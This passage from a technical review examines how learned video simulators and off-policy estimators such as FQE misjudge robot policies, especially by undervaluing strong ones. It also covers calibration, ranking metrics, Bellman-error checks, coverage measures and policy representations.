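Whether the simulator underestimates or overestimates a policy depends on what usually happens after the simulator goes wrong. Over 520 steps with $d = 0.05$, a policy with a true success rate of 0.9 would receive an estimate of about 0.55. With $d = 0.5$, the same policy would receive an estimate of 0.74, and a policy with a true success rate of 0.1 would receive 0.26.

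When success depends on a precise action late in the episode, $d$ is likely to be low. A gripper may have to close on a handle within a few millimetres, so a small error in the handle's generated position is enough to make it miss. Quevedo and colleagues found that their model reproduced arm movements well but often got objects wrong, and in one video an orange disappeared. They suggest that the training data contain far fewer images of contact than of free movement. *PlayWorld* (2026) warns that small errors in contact-rich tasks can quickly lead to false events and inconsistent policy rankings.

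This gets worse when successes are rare in the training data. If every logged lander crashed, a simulator could still learn from burns at greater heights that thrust slows the craft. But every recorded contact with the ground would be a crash, so the simulator might generate a crash even after a gentle descent, making a policy that flew correctly appear to fail.

Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) isolated this sort of error in *SC3-Eval*. They recorded a real robot clearing a table, then replayed its actions in four simulators from the same starting images. People scored the videos without knowing their source. Because the actions were the same, an accurate simulator should nearly always have produced the same outcome as the real robot.

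| Simulator | Real successes that also succeeded | Real lifting failures reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| SC3-Eval | 38% | 72% |
| Ctrl-World | 25% | 90% |
| IRASim | 5% | 92% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 2% | 77% |

All four simulators reproduced failures to lift an object much more reliably than successes. A lift can fail in many ways, but a video of a successful one has to get every stage right. If SC3-Eval also reproduced only 38% of a stronger policy's successes, replay would underestimate that policy whenever its true success rate was above 62%, even if every real failure became a simulated success.

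When the policy acted on the generated images (closed loop), the share of real successes that SC3-Eval matched rose to 53%. This figure is harder to interpret, because the tested policies were not very reliable and might have failed a second attempt on the real robot too. Tseng and colleagues argue that a policy can adjust to a displaced object, which partly corrects the simulator's drift. On the task in the training data, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.984 in closed loop and 0.959 with recorded actions. On a version with the destinations swapped, which was not in the training data, it was 0.870 in closed loop and 0.962 with recorded actions. Errors therefore don't always compound, but a policy's corrections seem to help less when the simulator wasn't trained on the task.

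### Simulators as competitors to RoboFQE

The clearest underestimates come from the study by Deng and colleagues, who compared RoboFQE with three simulators. They adapted WorldGym, Ctrl-World and a version of Cosmos, called Cosmos 2.5-AC, to the same logs. On CALVIN, the simulators had to generate all five subtasks in a row:

| Subtasks completed | True rate | WorldGym | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World |
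|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| At least 2 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| At least 3 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| At least 4 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| All 5 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two of the simulators are accurate on the first subtask, but none predicts that the policy will ever finish the chain. The simulated pass rate also falls from one subtask to the next. In Ctrl-World, it is 0.96, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.10 for the first four subtasks, while the true pass rate never drops below 0.93. A constant error per subtask could not produce this pattern. Deng and colleagues explain that errors make each new subtask start from more degraded images than the last.

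On LIBERO, they measured the absolute error as a percentage of the true discounted return:

| Task group | WorldGym | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 24.2% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Object | 22.2% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| Goal | 50.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Long | 69.2% | 54.4% | 58.8% |

RoboFQE's errors were smaller on every group of tasks, but Cosmos 2.5-AC still ranked policies fairly well on the three groups of shorter tasks. Its estimates there had correlations of 0.81 to 0.84 with the true returns of four checkpoints from one training run. On the long tasks, its correlation fell to 0.56 and WorldGym's was negative.

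The errors on the long tasks may come from late successes in the simulator as well as from false failures. The policy succeeds in 43% of episodes, but its discounted return is 0.029, which corresponds to a typical success at around step 270. With a discount factor of 0.99, a simulator whose successes came 70 steps later would halve the estimated return without changing the success rate. When Deng and colleagues tested a real arm without discounting, episodes lasted about 500 steps on average, but the simulators' errors were only 10% to 25%. The real tasks were different, so it is unclear how much discounting contributed. Ctrl-World's average error on the real arm was 10.3%, close enough to RoboFQE's 7.5% that the difference could be due to chance.

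Deng and colleagues have a stake in this comparison because they developed RoboFQE. They also trained the competing simulators themselves, with only 750 trajectories for each LIBERO group. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained their own simulator on about 95,000 trajectories, including about 19,000 failures. They also gave it earlier images and arm positions to reduce drift over long rollouts. A simulator trained on more data might not collapse so quickly on CALVIN.

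### Results from the simulators' developers

WorldGym itself reports underestimation. Quevedo and colleagues evaluated OpenVLA, a policy that takes images and written instructions, in LIBERO and in their learned model. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions to create weaker policies.

| Policy and tasks | True success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
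| OpenVLA, Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The training data included OpenVLA's own episodes in LIBERO, so a lack of similar behaviour can't explain the first four underestimates. The judge recognised about 95% of LIBERO successes, so its mistakes probably explain little of the underestimation. Errors in the generated images are a more likely cause, and the underestimation is largest on the long tasks.

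Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the simulator preserves the ranking of policies. This is true among the three noisy policies, but not when OpenVLA is included. Averaged over the four task groups, OpenVLA's true success rate is 0.67 and its simulated rate is 0.42, which is lower than the simulated rate of 0.50 for a noisy policy that almost always fails in reality. The standard errors are large enough that the reversal could be due to chance, but the simulated rates still don't reflect the real difference between the two policies. The simulator may not respond to small amounts of noise, and may instead generate roughly the episode that OpenVLA would have produced without the noise.

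As a share of the true rates, the shortfalls for OpenVLA are 24.2%, 22.2%, 50.0% and 66.0%. The first three match the WorldGym errors in Deng and colleagues' comparison to one decimal place, although Deng and colleagues evaluated different policies and discounted the returns. The match could be a coincidence, but it would be unwise to count the two sets of LIBERO results as independent evidence.

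Google DeepMind's simulator still underestimated policies' success rates, even though it used a much stronger video model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict all four of a two-armed robot's camera views. They evaluated eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged the results. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and simulated success rates rose roughly linearly with real ones but were lower.

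Choromanski and colleagues also tested the strongest policy in altered scenes. They edited the starting image to add unfamiliar backgrounds, toys or target objects, then built matching scenes in the real world. The correlation between simulated and real success across these changes was 0.86, but the simulated rates were again too low. They note that contact with small objects remains difficult for the model, and they show a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

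Tseng and colleagues reported an overall closed-loop correlation of 0.929 for SC3-Eval, across seven policies and three measures of success. This correlation would be the same if every simulated success rate were halved, so it doesn't measure absolute calibration, although they describe it that way. Their results also show how a safeguard could cause underestimation. SC3-Eval estimates the robot's actions from its own generated images and stops the rollout if the estimated actions differ too much from those the policy requested. When a stricter threshold raised the share of stopped rollouts from 5% to 10%, the correlation on the familiar task fell from 0.984 to 0.941. Tseng and colleagues think that most of the additional stops turned would-be successes into failures.

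Correlation and ranking errors are nevertheless the usual measures in this field, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) also used correlations when it compared five simulators on 17 of WorldGym's real-robot tasks.

A learned simulator that underestimates strong policies can still be more accurate than a hand-built one. In *RLVR-World* (2025), video models estimated the real success rates of four policies on six drawer tasks more accurately than the hand-built SIMPLER simulators did.

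### Simulators that predict too much success

A simulator trained mainly on successful demonstrations may generate a video in which the object rises with the gripper even after a missed grasp, because the object usually rose in the training data. In that case, $d$ in the formula above is high.

Deng and colleagues trained WorldGym and Cosmos 2.5-AC on human demonstrations alone and found errors above 100% on several LIBERO task groups. An estimated return cannot fall below zero, so an underestimate can be wrong by at most 100%. Some of the estimates must therefore have been more than twice the true return. Adding attempts by partly trained policies to the training data reduced the errors of both simulators.

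*DreamTrue* (2026) reports how such an error varies with the strength of the policy. The study replayed 240 action sequences from four robot policies, and people judged whether the generated videos showed success. For the baseline simulator, the best straight line through the results was

$$\hat{J} = 0.919\,J + 0.087.$$

The line predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds and is almost exactly right for one that always does. The baseline therefore compressed the differences between policies without underestimating the strong ones. Most of the false successes came from failed grasps. The rollouts were open-loop, so the policies couldn't react to errors in the images, and closed-loop results might differ.

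The rate of false success also varies between video models. *MiraBench* (2026) altered prompts so that the task should fail, then checked whether the generated video showed success. About 30 clips were tested per model, and false success appeared in 60% of those from DreamDojo-2B and none of those from Wan2.1-14B. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven simulators over more than 324,000 rollouts and found that reliability depends on the mix of training data as well as on the model's design.

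Adding failures to the training data can replace overestimation with underestimation. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), new failures from robot policies reduced a measure of excess optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but they also lowered the predicted values of actions that succeeded. In another test, every altered replay was labelled a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. Optimism fell again, but the average value for successful actions dropped to 0.147. An analyst who measured only false successes would count both changes as improvements, even though they could make a strong policy look worse.

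### Models that adapt to the policy under evaluation

A simulator that is accurate for one set of policies may be inaccurate for another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits flaws in the generated video. In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed adapting the simulator to each policy through policy-conditioned environment models, which take a description of the policy as an extra input.

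The real environment doesn't change with the policy, so it may seem odd that the model should. The reason is that a model with limited capacity and data cannot be accurate everywhere. Ordinary training minimises the average prediction error $\ell$ over the logged state-action pairs, whose distribution is $\mu$. The estimate for a policy $\pi$ depends on the error where that policy goes, which is

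$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ell(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\omega(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)\big], \qquad \omega(s,a) = \frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d_\pi$ is here the distribution of state-action pairs under $\pi$. Suppose gentle contact with the ground makes up 0.1% of the logged lander transitions but 5% of a strong policy's. Ordinary training gives errors there a fiftieth of the weight they should have for that policy. Weighting the training errors by $\omega$ corrects this, but the analyst would have to train a new simulator for every policy.

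*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (2022) instead aimed to train one model with low error under many possible target policies, since analysts will want to use it for policies not yet chosen. A policy-conditioned model goes further by varying its predictions with the policy. During training, it receives descriptions of the policies that produced the data and can learn which regions matter for each. It then uses the description of a new policy to adjust its predictions for that policy.

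Giving the simulator a description of the policy should work best when the log comes from many different policies and the new one resembles some of them. If the log contains no gentle landings, the description cannot supply those missing outcomes. A model trained only on weak policies also has to extrapolate from their descriptions to a strong policy's, as a policy-to-return regressor does.

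## Splits, calibration plots and other tests for the bias

A team that can run strong policies, usually in simulation, can measure directly whether an estimator undervalues them. However, noise in the returns or the way the analyst groups the policies can make a sound estimator appear to undervalue them. When nobody can run the strong policies, other checks can show that an estimate is unreliable, but they seldom show whether it is too high or too low.

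### A protocol for the performance split

Suppose a team has 2,000 lander policies, from very bad to very good, and wants to test a regressor that predicts a policy's return. The procedure below extends the design of Zhang and colleagues with a test set that all regressors share and a way to tune them without using strong policies.

1. Run each policy for two separate batches of episodes. Sort the policies by their average return in one batch, and treat the average from the other batch as the true return.
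2. Set aside 400 policies at random as the test set, so that it covers the whole range.
3. Train a regressor on the weakest 320 of the remaining 1,600. As a control, train another on 320 drawn at random from the same 1,600.
4. Repeat with the weakest 640, 960 and 1,280, each time with a control of equal size.
5. Tune each regressor with its own training policies only.
6. Divide the sorted test policies into five bands, and report the signed bias in each band with its standard error.

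Using two separate batches prevents luck from being mistaken for estimator bias. If the same ten episodes are used both to place a policy in the top band and to measure its true return, that band will contain many policies that were merely lucky, and a perfect estimator will seem to undervalue them. The second batch should also be large, because for a success rate near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11 with 20 episodes and 0.02 with 700. Fu and colleagues ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, used 700 per policy for simulated grasping and 3,000 for the video game *Pong*.

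Every regressor is tested on the same 400 policies, so a difference in their errors must come from training. Comparing several cut-offs also gives some evidence about what causes the bias. If the bias in the top band shrinks steadily as the cut-off rises, distance from the training data is a plausible explanation. If the bias drops suddenly, the training set may have begun to include something new, such as safe landings.

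For tuning, the team can fit the regressor to the weakest 256 of its 320 training policies and use the strongest 64 to compare settings, including when to stop training. This test extrapolates much less far than the real one, so the chosen settings may still fail on stronger policies.

For FQE and learned simulators, the team should split the log by behaviour policy, keeping every episode from the weak policies. Filtering individual episodes by return would remove the rare successes and distort the record of what each action does. In the five-stage chain, a log without the successful episodes would contain only failures at stage 5, whichever action the agent chose.

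The DOPE benchmark, by Fu and colleagues, already contains suitable logs. For each of four simulated robots, it has logs from random, medium and expert policies, along with 11 target policies that range from random to expert performance. An analyst can fit an estimator to the random or medium log, then use it to evaluate the best target policies.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, varied the gap more gradually. They kept an expert target policy fixed and produced the logs by adding increasing amounts of noise to its actions. On a simulated hopping robot, FQE's average error was 1% of the average true value with the expert's own data, 3% at a noise level of 0.1, 40% at 0.4 and 22% at 0.5. These are absolute errors, which don't show whether FQE's estimates were too low, so a team repeating the test should also record the sign.

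### Checkpoints from a single training run

DOPE's 11 target policies for each of those robots are snapshots of one training run. Return rises with training time, and other things may too, such as the size of the network's weights. A regressor could learn to predict return from that size. It would then do well on later checkpoints of the same run but fail on a strong policy that someone trained differently or wrote by hand.

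An estimator may predict the value of strong checkpoints well partly because they resemble weaker checkpoints from the same run. To test for this, a team can train on weak checkpoints from some runs and test on strong checkpoints from others. If the errors are larger than for strong checkpoints from the training runs, some of the apparent accuracy came from similarity within a run. Holding out all the policies produced by one training algorithm is a harder test of the same kind.

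The other half of DOPE allows this, because its policies come from four algorithms with various settings and three random seeds each. For a similar collection, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that errors tended to be highest for policies from D4PG, lower for those from CRR and lowest for those from behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions, so its policies stay close to the data, while D4PG has no such constraint. A test that used only cloned policies would have made the estimators look more accurate than they were.

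### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot, with true returns on the horizontal axis, needs different markers for training and test policies, because a good fit to the training policies can otherwise hide a poor one elsewhere. Consider four test policies on a task with returns between 0 and 1:

| True return | Predicted return | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | −0.32 |
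| 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | −0.64 |

The four points lie exactly on the line $\hat{J} = 0.16 + 0.2J$. The slope of 0.2 means that a real improvement of 0.1 raises the prediction by only 0.02. The intercept of 0.16 is the prediction for a policy that earns nothing, if the line continues that far. The line crosses the diagonal at $J = 0.2$ and stays below it for higher values of $J$, so the estimator underestimates good policies despite the positive intercept.

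The estimator ranks the four policies perfectly, but its mean bias is −0.40. If a team requires an estimated return of at least 0.5 before deployment, it will reject all four, although three have true returns that high. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library for off-policy evaluation, includes error rates for deciding whether a policy exceeds a safety threshold.

An estimator that subtracted 0.40 from every true return would have the same mean bias with a slope of 1. We can separate such a shift from compression by fitting a line with slope $b$ to the test points. If $u$ is the scatter around that line, then

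$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + (1-b)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(J) + \mathrm{Var}(u).$$

For the four policies, this gives $0.16 + 0.032 + 0 = 0.192$. With a pure shift of −0.40, the middle term would be zero.

The mean bias can also hide compression completely. Adding 0.40 to each of the four predictions would bring the mean bias to zero, but the estimator would then overrate the weakest policy by 0.24 and underrate the best by 0.24. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on learned simulators for surgical robots, defines a mean bias error with the same sign convention, the simulated success rate minus the real one. Reporting the mean bias separately for weak and strong policies would show where overestimates and underestimates cancel.

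A straight-line fit can hide a plateau, where predictions rise with the true return up to some point and then level off, so the estimator no longer distinguishes good policies from better ones. If the plateau begins near the highest return in the training set, the estimator may be unable to predict higher values, or it may have learned no features that separate the strongest policies.

Fu and colleagues' scatter plots show two failures. One of their learned simulators gave all policies similar values on tasks where it did worse than a version of FQE. That version of FQE greatly overestimated poor policies on tasks where it did worse than the simulator. Both failures flatten the fitted line, so it is useful to check the individual points as well.

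The spread around the line determines whether compressed predictions still rank policies correctly. Suppose the slope is 0.2 and the predictions scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.03. If two policies' true returns differ by 0.2, their predictions differ by 0.04 on average, and the estimator puts them in the wrong order about one time in six. With a slope of 1 and the same scatter, it would almost never put them in the wrong order.

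### Value error and ranking

Rank correlation, or Spearman's $\rho$, compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true returns. If $d_i$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks and there are no ties among the $n$ policies, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Regret is the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy with the highest prediction. Regret@$k$ instead subtracts the highest true return among the $k$ policies with the highest predictions.

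The size of a ranking mistake doesn't affect $\rho$. Swapping two neighbouring policies costs the same whether their true returns differ by 0.2 or by 0.001, a difference that could easily be noise. For this reason, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies that the estimator puts in the wrong order, the violation $v_{ij}$ is the gap between their true returns, and for all other pairs it is zero. The measure takes the worst violation for each policy and averages over policies:

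$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_j v_{ij}.$$

Here are three sets of predictions for policies with true returns of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0:

| Predictions | Mean bias | Rank correlation | Regret | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24, 0.28, 0.32, 0.36 | −0.40 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0.91, 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.80, 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |

The compressed predictions score best on all three ranking measures and have by far the largest bias. In the other two rows, the predictions are close to the truth but rank one pair in the wrong order.

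DOPE reports value error and ranking separately because the two often disagree in practice too. These are some of its results for a robot arm that inserts a ball and a simulated humanoid that runs:

| Task | Estimator | Absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert ball | Variational power method | 79.25 | 0.61 |
| Insert ball | Autoregressive simulator | 17.13 | −0.33 |
| Humanoid run | Importance sampling | 27.89 | 0.91 |
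| Humanoid run | Feed-forward simulator | 30.12 | 0.35 |

The variational power method, which reweights logged rewards, had more than four times the simulator's error on the ball task but ranked the policies far better. On the humanoid task, two estimators with similar errors had very different correlations.

The right measure depends on the decision. *π2vec* (2023) recommends value error for estimating each policy's value, and rank correlation and regret for choosing among policies. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which focuses on healthcare, omits mean squared error because estimates used for selection only need to correlate well with true values.

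That reasoning holds when the same model estimates the value of every candidate. It can fail when the team compares those estimates with the directly measured value of the policy already in use. If that policy has a true return of 0.4, none of the compressed predictions in the example exceeds it, so the team would keep the old policy even though three of the four candidates are better.

Ranking measures also need a reasonable number of policies. An estimator that orders four policies at random gets the whole order right one time in 24. *H2RBench* (2026) had only four methods per task, which made statistics for single tasks unstable, so it pooled 16 pairs of method and task. But pooling brings in differences between tasks, so an estimator that only separates easy tasks from hard ones could have a high pooled correlation. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for each task.

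### Why calibrated predictions look too low for the best policies

Suppose an estimator can't tell apart two kinds of lander policy, one with a true return of 0.6 and the other with 1.0. The two kinds are equally common, so it predicts 0.8 for both. Among policies with a prediction of 0.8, the average true return is 0.8, so the estimator is calibrated. But an analyst who looks only at the best policies will find that it underestimates every one of them by 0.2.

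In symbols, calibration means $\mathbb{E}[J \mid \hat{J}] = \hat{J}$, which does not imply $\mathbb{E}[\hat{J} \mid J] = J$. We can work out how large the apparent bias should be. If the estimator is calibrated, its error $J - \hat{J}$ is uncorrelated with its prediction, so the covariance of $\hat{J}$ and $J$ equals the variance of $\hat{J}$. The best straight line through a plot of predicted against true returns therefore has the slope

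$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{J})}{\mathrm{Var}(J)} = R^2,$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in true returns that the predictions explain. A calibrated estimator that explains 70% of the variance has a slope of 0.7 on the plot. This compression comes from imperfect information and would occur even if the training set contained plenty of strong policies.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, studied the same problem in forecasts of extreme events. In their simulation, the best possible forecast explains a third of the variance. They compared it with a forecast that is always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the inflated one 6.96. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the inflated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. A team that chose its estimator only by its error on the strongest policies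 could likewise end up with one that overrates every policy.

The random-split control shows how much of the apparent bias comes from imperfect information. Its regressor was trained on strong policies as well as weak ones, so if it underestimates the top band by 0.03 and the regressor trained only on weak policies underestimates it by 0.40, about 0.37 comes from the choice of training data. If returns are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the control's predictions explain roughly 94% of the variance in returns in the pendulum results of Zhang and colleagues. A calibrated estimator of that quality would underestimate a policy with a return of 0.9 by about 0.02. The typical error on the performance split was about 0.42, so imperfect information can account for very little of it.

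Grouping by predicted return also avoids the trap. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) advises putting nearby predictions into buckets and comparing each bucket's average prediction with its average outcome. For a calibrated estimator, the two averages should agree apart from chance. The four compressed predictions from the earlier example average 0.30, while the true returns average 0.70. If those are all the test policies with predictions in that range, imperfect information can't explain the gap.

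This works only if the analyst hasn't selected the test policies by their true returns. In the example with returns of 0.6 and 1.0, a test set of policies above 0.7 would contain only the better kind. The bucket's average true return would be 1.0 against a prediction of 0.8, so the calibrated estimator's predictions would again look too low. The protocol avoids this because its test set covers the whole range. Calibration also depends on the mix of policies, so results from a test set with equal numbers at every level may not hold for the candidates a team will evaluate.

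### Held-out Bellman error

Without true returns, an analyst can still check whether a Q-function is consistent with its own one-step targets, using transitions that FQE didn't train on. The gap between a value and its expected target is the Bellman error $\varepsilon(s,a)$. It is the same as FQE's one-step error, except that the target uses the Q-function under test instead of the previous round's. But Fujimoto and colleagues showed that a Q-function can have a small Bellman error and still be very inaccurate, for two reasons.

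One is cancellation. If $\Delta = Q - Q^\pi$ is the value error, the Bellman error is

$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',\pi(s'))\big],$$

so value errors of the same sign at successive steps largely cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a Q-function that is 100 points too low everywhere has a Bellman error of only −1. A Q-function whose errors are +1 or −1 at random has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1 as well. In general, if that average is 1 along the target policy's path, the average value error can lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 100. Underestimates of a strong policy are likely to be hard to detect in this way, because leaving out the landing bonus lowers the values of all the steps that lead up to it.

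Such an error could show up at an episode's final transition, where the target is just the reward. But each episode has only one final transition, and if the log has no safe landings, none of its final transitions show how the strong policy's episodes end.

The Bellman error check can also fail because transitions are missing from the log. Suppose the target policy would fire the engine just above the pad, and the log has no examples of this. A Q-function can assign any value $v$ to firing there and set the value one step earlier to $r + \gamma v$. The logged transition between the two then has a Bellman error of zero for every choice of $v$, whether the Q-function predicts a landing or a crash.

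Fujimoto and colleagues compared FQE with Bellman residual minimisation, which trains a Q-function to make its Bellman error as small as possible. These are the results on held-out data at the highest noise level, with the value error as a share of the average true value:

| Task | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
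| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

An analyst who chose the Q-function with the lower Bellman error would have picked the less accurate one on every task. The environments and target policies were deterministic, so chance can't explain the result. The check is even harder in a random environment, because the noise in a single logged outcome around the expected target inflates the squared error even for the true Q-function.

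The Bellman error tracked the value error when Fujimoto and colleagues compared Q-functions from the same algorithm on the target policy's own data. These Q-functions had similar biases, so their errors cancelled to a similar degree. This result is of little help in OPE, where the data come from other policies.

Irpan and colleagues found that a closely related measure, the temporal-difference error, was also a poor guide to which policies were best. Its rank correlation with true success was −0.37 and −0.51 in two simulated grasping tests but 0.48 for 15 policies on a real robot, so an analyst would not have known in advance which sign to expect. Residuals may be more useful for correcting estimates, as in Bellman calibration, than for verifying them.

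### Coverage and comparisons between estimators

Coverage measures describe the data rather than the fitted model. When the action probabilities are known, a simple measure is the average importance weight across the logged episodes. It should be about 1, so a value far below 1 suggests that the log lacks the target policy's typical episodes. In the earlier example of a landing that takes ten burns, the average over 1,000 episodes would usually be below 0.01.

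DOPE suggests that coverage matters a good deal. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 on the half of the benchmark with broad logs and similar target policies, and 0.25 on the half with greater mismatch. The halves also contain different tasks, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

Low coverage suggests that an estimate may be wrong but doesn't prove it. In the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, noise ensured that no logged action exactly matched the expert's, so by a strict definition the logs had no coverage. Yet at a noise level of 0.1, FQE's errors were only 3% to 13% of the average true value. A useful measure of coverage has to count nearby actions, and how near they must be depends on how well the network generalises.

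For a Q-function that is linear in features $\phi$, *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) describes a check that accounts for the features. It uses the matrix

$$A = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)^\top\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s',\pi)^\top\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the logged data. If the smallest singular value of $A$ is close to zero, the log barely constrains the weights in some direction. For instance, if the only logged feature is 1 and the next one is $1/0.99$, then $A = 0$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The reward is zero whatever the true weight, so the log contains no information about it. An analyst can compute this from the log, but the result means little if the chosen features can't represent the strong policy's values.

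The same work turns this idea into a tournament between candidate Q-functions. For each pair, it multiplies a candidate's Bellman residuals by either candidate's predicted values and averages the products over the data. The averages should be near zero for the true Q-function, because chance variation cancels instead of being squared. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) extends the theory to cases where no candidate is exactly right, and bounds the winner's error relative to the best candidate's. The winner will still undervalue the strong policy if every candidate does.

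Disagreement between estimators is easier to compute. An analyst can train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. A wide spread shows that the data don't determine the answer. But if all the networks' predictions shift towards the same training average on unfamiliar policies, the networks will agree closely on an estimate that is too low.

Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, choose among estimators by comparing each with a less biased reference. They repeatedly split the log at random, compute the estimate on one part and an importance-weighted estimate on the other, and choose the estimator with the smallest average squared difference between the two. On nine real-world datasets, this was more accurate than earlier selection methods. Their setting has one action per episode. For the lander that needs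 ten burns, the importance-weighted reference would almost always leave out the landing bonus, so cross-validation would favour estimators that also leave it out.

If the log comes from several policies, an analyst can hold one out and treat it as the target, an approach that Cief and colleagues attribute to Saito and colleagues (2021). The held-out policy's own episodes give its value directly, without new runs. If the analyst holds out the strongest policy and trains only on the others, the test becomes a small performance split, which can show both the sign and size of the bias. Cief and colleagues object that an estimator's accuracy varies greatly between target policies, so a good result for the held-out policy may not carry over. The real candidate may also be much stronger than any logged policy, so the test would cover only the first part of the extrapolation.

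## Policy representations and new training policies as remedies

A policy-to-return regressor may undervalue a strong policy because its input represents the policy poorly or because no training policy is similar. Some researchers have designed representations that should generalise better from weak policies to strong ones. Others use the regressor to find better policies, run them and add their measured returns to the training set. Only new runs can reveal rewards that no earlier policy earned, but off-policy evaluation is meant to avoid running new policies.

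### Weights and behaviour

The most direct description of a policy is the list of its network's weights. The list is complete, but many different lists produce the same behaviour. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list without changing the policy's actions. For pole balancing, Harb and colleagues used policies with one hidden layer of 30 units, and those units can be ordered in about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ ways. A regressor that takes raw weights as input has to learn from examples that all these orderings have the same return.

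Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem with a permutation-invariant encoder. For layer $i$ of the policy network, let $w_{i,j}$ be the weights and bias that feed unit $j$ of the next layer, and let $n_i$ be the number of such units. The encoder passes each $w_{i,j}$ through a small network $f_i$ and averages the results,

$$z_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} f_i(w_{i,j}),$$

then joins the averages for all layers into one vector. The average doesn't depend on the order of the units, but the invariance is incomplete. Reordering one layer's units also reorders the entries of each $w_{i+1,j}$, and $f_{i+1}$ can respond to that. The averaging also discards something that matters. If we swapped a lander network's two outputs, so that the main engine received the side engines' signal, every $z_i$ would stay the same although the craft would fly very differently. Trained policies are unlikely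 to differ in exactly this way, so the flaw may do little harm in practice.

Other descriptions start from what the policy does. Zhang and colleagues arrange them by how much they discard:

| Description | Two policies match if they have | Example of a difference it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | The same weights | None |
| Actions | The same action probabilities in every state | The order of hidden units |
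| State transitions | The same next-state probabilities in every state | Two actions with the same physical effect |
| Value profile | The same expected return from every state | An approach from the left or the right, if both earn the same |

Policies that match on one row also match on every row below it, with one exception. If rewards depend on the action as well as the state, policies with the same transitions can have different values. For example, a burn too weak to move a landed craft still uses fuel.

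Zhang and colleagues compared distances between policies in small grid mazes with increasing amounts of randomness. In some mazes, the action-based distance did not reflect that two policies had different outcomes. The value-based distance quickly became uninformative as randomness increased. Only the transition-based distance separated the policies in every case. The value-based description had the lowest errors when the regressor trained on the weakest fifth of policies, but the maze results suggest that it might lose this advantage in a very random environment.

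### Fingerprints from learned probe states

The fingerprint that Harb and colleagues devised describes a policy by its actions in a few artificial states. If $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_n$ are these probe states, the predicted return is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = U\big(\pi(\tilde{s}_1), \dots, \pi(\tilde{s}_n)\big),$$

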